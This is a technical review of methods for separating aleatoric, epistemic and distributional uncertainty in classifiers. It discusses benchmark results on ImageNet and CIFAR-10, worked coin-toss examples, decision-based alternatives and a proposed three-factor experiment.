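In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce a second-order distribution, including ensembles, evidential networks and Posterior Networks. For these twelve, they split the entropy in the standard way into an aleatoric score and an epistemic score (the mutual information), then computed the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

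The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Corrupting some of the images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, hardly lowered the correlations on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the standard split fails to separate the sources.

However, two scores can also be correlated because the uncertainties they measure are. If blurred photographs are rare in the training set, a blurred photograph is both hard to label and unlike most training examples, so accurate scores for both uncertainties would be high. De Jong and colleagues prove more generally that if the true uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be too. A method that reported the total entropy twice would also produce correlated scores, so the correlation doesn't show whether a method has separated the two uncertainties.

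Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this and found that ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, they replaced the aleatoric score with disagreement among human annotators. This disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.45 with the epistemic scores, so they attribute the remaining correlation to the decomposition.

That figure is probably too low, because human votes are a noisy measure of ambiguity, with many ties, and noise weakens any correlation. Even when Mucsányi and colleagues picked each method's best score for predicting human disagreement, almost all the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. A correlation of 0.45 with the human votes is therefore about as high as any score achieved, and the true overlap between the sources could be much larger.

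The Mahalanobis distance in a network's features is better evidence that lower correlations are possible. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. It was unrelated to human disagreement, and it was the best of 18 methods at telling corrupted images from clean ones. But it was trained on corruptions of the same kind and severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

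### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues replaced the correlation test with two experiments. In one, they retrained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the training data. The epistemic score should fall as the data grow, and the aleatoric score should stay the same. In the other, they randomly swapped 0% to 100% of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric score. They used CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST, a small wine dataset and brain recordings.

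They treat the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in for the true uncertainty, and write r for its correlation with a score. Their "disentanglement error" is the average of four numbers:

- |r − 1| for the aleatoric score under label noise;
- |r − 1| for the epistemic score under changes in data size;
- |r| for the aleatoric score under changes in data size;
- |r| for the epistemic score under label noise.

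A perfect pair of scores has an error of 0. Reporting the total entropy twice would give about 0.5, because the first two terms would be 0 and the last two would be 1. Two random numbers would also give about 0.5, with those values reversed. Averaged over the four datasets, the standard entropy split had an error between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers sampled the networks, which is only slightly better than no separation. A competing method, which estimates variances in the logits, did worse, at 0.51 to 0.73.

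The ImageNet result, for an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch, is more encouraging. The table gives the size of each correlation with the loss of accuracy.

| Score | Changing the label noise | Changing the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
| Epistemic | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.974 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic score responded only to the change in the amount of data, as it should, while the aleatoric score also responded to the change in class overlap. This suggests that disagreement between networks can measure a shortage of data without also measuring class overlap, even though the two scores may be correlated across images.

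But the experiment had only four noise levels and one run. If accuracy fell in equal steps while a score went 1, 2, 2, 1, the correlation would be exactly zero even though the score had doubled at the middle two levels. A correlation also ignores the size of a change. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a more informative measure for label noise, the percentage rise in the epistemic score divided by the percentage rise in the aleatoric score.

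Pretraining can keep the sources from separating. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks for CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights, the networks hardly disagreed, and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. The overall error was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining may explain some of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, where they used pretrained networks. It doesn't explain their CIFAR-10 results, which came from a network trained from scratch, according to de Jong and colleagues.

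Jiménez and colleagues explain one way a shortage of data can raise the aleatoric score. In regression, a network that learns a variance can't distinguish noise in the data from its own systematic error, so the learned variance is roughly the noise variance plus the square of that error. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned variance is about 0.26. They show this with an ensemble fitted to a curve that oscillates too fast for the networks to follow. The true noise is close to zero, but the aleatoric estimate is high. The epistemic estimate is low because all the networks make the same mistake.

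Even without such errors, an aleatoric score has to change as the amount of data grows. For example, a Bayesian might start with a flat prior over the bias of a fair coin. The table gives the standard aleatoric score, which is the entropy of one toss averaged over the Bayesian's beliefs about the bias, assuming that exactly half the observed tosses land heads.

| Tosses so far | Fair coin | Coin with two heads |
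|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.653 | 0.252 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 0.051 |
| True value | 0.693 | 0 |

The true aleatoric uncertainty is fixed but initially unknown, so its estimate has to change. Exact Bayesian inference would therefore fail the test that de Jong and colleagues set for the aleatoric score. A fairer test would check whether the score approaches the true value.

Aldomà and colleagues cite both benchmarks in their case for a third source. But if methods have trouble separating two sources, that is a problem with the methods and doesn't show that a third exists.

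### Different scores for different tasks

Scores that separate the sources imperfectly could still improve decisions. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* with scores derived from loss functions. Total uncertainty is the classifier's estimate of the loss from its averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is its estimate of the loss that would remain if the true label probabilities were known, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

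The log loss gives the usual entropy and mutual information. The zero-one loss counts only whether the predicted label is wrong, and its epistemic score is zero if all the networks favour the same class. The two losses can rank inputs differently, as in this example with two networks and two classes:

| Predictions of the two networks | Mutual information | Zero-one epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
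| 90–10 and 60–40 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 60–40 and 30–70 | 0.046 | 0.10 |

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that it is best to reject the predictions with the highest expected loss first. A classifier should therefore rank its predictions by total uncertainty, calculated with the loss that matters to the user. Separating the sources of uncertainty doesn't help if the only choice is between predicting and abstaining.

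The table compares how well epistemic scores from three losses detect unfamiliar inputs. It gives the AUROC for an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. The Brier loss is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| Unfamiliar images | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| SVHN | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

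Mutual information, the score from the log loss, was also the best for dropout and for the Laplace approximation. So the best measure depends on the task. But the table compares epistemic scores only with each other, and the practical argument for separating the sources holds only if epistemic scores beat total or aleatoric uncertainty.

Other experiments suggest that the sources often don't separate. Mucsányi and colleagues found that aleatoric scores were almost always better than epistemic ones at detecting corrupted ImageNet images. Corruption makes an image harder to label, which should raise the aleatoric score and could explain this result. That explanation doesn't apply to an experiment by de Jong and colleagues, who removed one class from the training set and tested whether each score could detect it. They expected an AUROC near 50% for the aleatoric score, since the networks had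 learned nothing about label noise in the missing class. Averaged over the four datasets, the ensembles reached 74.3% with the aleatoric score and 74.1% with the epistemic score. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the networks gave the new class the same features as the known ones.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in the software package *probly* to compare a wider range of methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. A single ordinary network was hard to beat at rejecting doubtful predictions, and evidential and Posterior Networks did worse. The benchmark tests the detection of unfamiliar images separately on near sets (SSB-hard and NINCO), which resemble ImageNet, and far sets (iNaturalist and Textures). On the far sets, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the ordinary network, while evidential and Posterior Networks were again among the worst.

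Mucsányi and colleagues had found these two kinds of network very good at predicting which of their own labels were wrong. But the networks were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the measure was accuracy on the images left after rejecting the most uncertain ones. Better error detection doesn't necessarily make a classifier more useful if it also makes more errors.

The ImageNet results fit the theorems showing that the losses of such networks don't determine a meaningful precision. They are less informative about Prior Networks, which also train on outliers.

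Some evidence suggests that treating two sources separately can improve predictions. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained ensemble with two numbers fitted on validation data. One makes every network's prediction sharper or flatter, and the other changes how far the networks' logits lie from their mean. Ordinary calibration has only one number, so it can't reduce one kind of uncertainty while increasing the other. On text classification, adding the second number lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with established calibration methods. It also made prediction sets, the lists of labels meant to include the right one with a given probability, up to 20% shorter. But both numbers are fitted to familiar inputs, and neither represents a third source.

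### Which labels to buy

Malinin and Gales mentioned active learning as an application in 2018. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier tested it on handwritten digits and medical images, again comparing only epistemic scores. Selecting examples with the zero-one score required the fewest labels, which makes sense because a new label is most useful where plausible networks would predict different classes.

The *probly* benchmark also includes total uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, the researchers started with 1,000 labelled examples and labelled another 1,000 in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. Most methods did worse than an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. Choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by epistemic uncertainty,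 possibly because the aleatoric part is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful.

On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, but mostly because they were better classifiers. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, ensembles matched an ordinary network trained with margin sampling. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty.

These results count against the usual advice to choose which examples to label by their epistemic uncertainty, at least with present estimates. De Jong and colleagues warn against drawing broader conclusions from such tests, because a good aleatoric score may be closer to the true epistemic uncertainty than a poor epistemic score is.

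The experiments also don't test distributional uncertainty, because in standard active learning the unlabelled examples come from the same dataset as the labelled ones, so hardly any of them are out of distribution. A test would need an unlabelled pool that also contains unfamiliar inputs, and would have to specify which of them the classifier should learn. For a digit classifier, an image of a digit in a new style of handwriting would be worth labelling, but an image of a lorry would not.

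### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two categories are too crude for the many ideas researchers express with them. They recommend deriving the measure of uncertainty from a decision and its loss function.

The blurred digit, the odd but genuine 7 and the lorry show how this might work. Suppose that the loss is 10 for a wrong label, 1 for a new scan, 2 for asking a person, 8 for discarding a real digit and 0 for discarding anything else. The classifier splits its probability evenly between two digits in all three cases. A new scan would make the blurred digit clear, but a person couldn't read the existing scan. A person would recognise the odd 7 and the lorry at once. The table gives the expected loss of each action.

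| Action | Blurred digit | Odd 7 | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label it now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Scan it again, then label it | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Ask a person | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Discard it | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The best action differs in each case, as Malinin and Gales would expect, but this depends on which actions are available. If the system can't discard anything, the odd 7 and the lorry both go to a person, and separating model uncertainty from distributional uncertainty doesn't change what the system does.

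A score that ranks inputs by unfamiliarity is still not enough to decide when to discard one. If an input could be either an oddly written 7 or a lorry, discarding it has a lower expected loss than asking a person only when the probability of a real digit is below a quarter. The system needs that probability, or a threshold chosen for these losses, and no general decomposition of entropy provides either.

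Bickford Smith and colleagues also criticise BALD, a common active-learning rule that chooses inputs by mutual information. They point out that BALD only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. With the coin, for example, the total entropy before the first toss is 0.693 nats and the mutual information is 0.193. Unlimited tosses will remove none of the entropy if the coin is fair and all of it if the coin has two heads. The mutual information is the correct average reduction under the flat prior, but it can be far from the reduction for a particular coin.

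Their proposal works best when the decision is known in advance. Someone who publishes a classifier for many users may not know what actions those users can take or how harmful their mistakes would be. Separate scores could then help with different decisions, provided that each score measures the source of uncertainty it is named after. Bickford Smith and colleagues also want researchers to evaluate uncertainty against something outside the model, since a classifier's uncertainty need not match its performance or the spread in the data.

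### A test with three factors

A more decisive experiment would vary label noise, the amount of training data and the distribution shift independently. With three levels of each there would be 27 combinations, but only nine training conditions, because one can apply the shift at test time. Each classifier would report three scores. If the scores separate the sources as Malinin and Gales defined them, the results should look like this:

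| Change | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More label noise | rises | stays the same | stays the same |
| Less training data | stays the same | rises | stays the same |
| Larger shift | stays the same | stays the same | rises |

The first column needs the allowance illustrated by the coins because more data improves the estimate of data uncertainty. Label noise can also affect model uncertainty, depending on how it is measured. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of a coin's estimated bias is about 0.05 if half were heads and 0.03 if 90% were, so noisier labels leave the probability less well determined. But the mutual information is about 0.005 nats in both cases. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure before deciding what it means for model uncertainty to stay the same.

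The middle entry in the last row is the most controversial. Many Bayesians expect model uncertainty to rise under a shift. De Jong and colleagues define out-of-distribution inputs as those from parts of the domain not covered by the training data, where networks should disagree more. More training data from the original domain wouldn't settle the question, as the results from the small Bayesian models showed.

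Adding *unlabelled* inputs from the new domain would be more informative, because they show what inputs there look like but not how to label them. A score based on input density should then fall, while disagreement about the labels should remain. This would show whether the two scores measure different things, even if both start out high for the same unfamiliar inputs.

Creating a shift that leaves data uncertainty unchanged is harder. De Jong and colleagues leave shifts out of their disentanglement error partly because a classifier may already have learned that blur or compression makes labels less certain. Artificial data would avoid the problem. For example, one could train on digits with a grey background, test on the same digits with coloured backgrounds, and swap the labels at the same known rate in both sets. The true label probabilities would then be the same before and after the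 shift.

Several studies have used parts of this design. The noisy-digit test of 2018 varied how hard familiar images were to label and added unfamiliar ones, but didn't vary training-set size. De Jong and colleagues used separate experiments to vary label noise, vary training-set size and test a missing class. Aldomà and colleagues varied the swapped labels and the share of house numbers, but not training-set size.

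An illustration in *probly* combines all three factors in one data stream with noisy labels. When the inputs suddenly change, the epistemic score of a random forest jumps, then falls as the forest learns from new examples, while the aleatoric score stays high. But the shift and the amount of relevant data change together, and the forest produces only two scores. None of these studies varies all three factors independently and reports a separate score for each.
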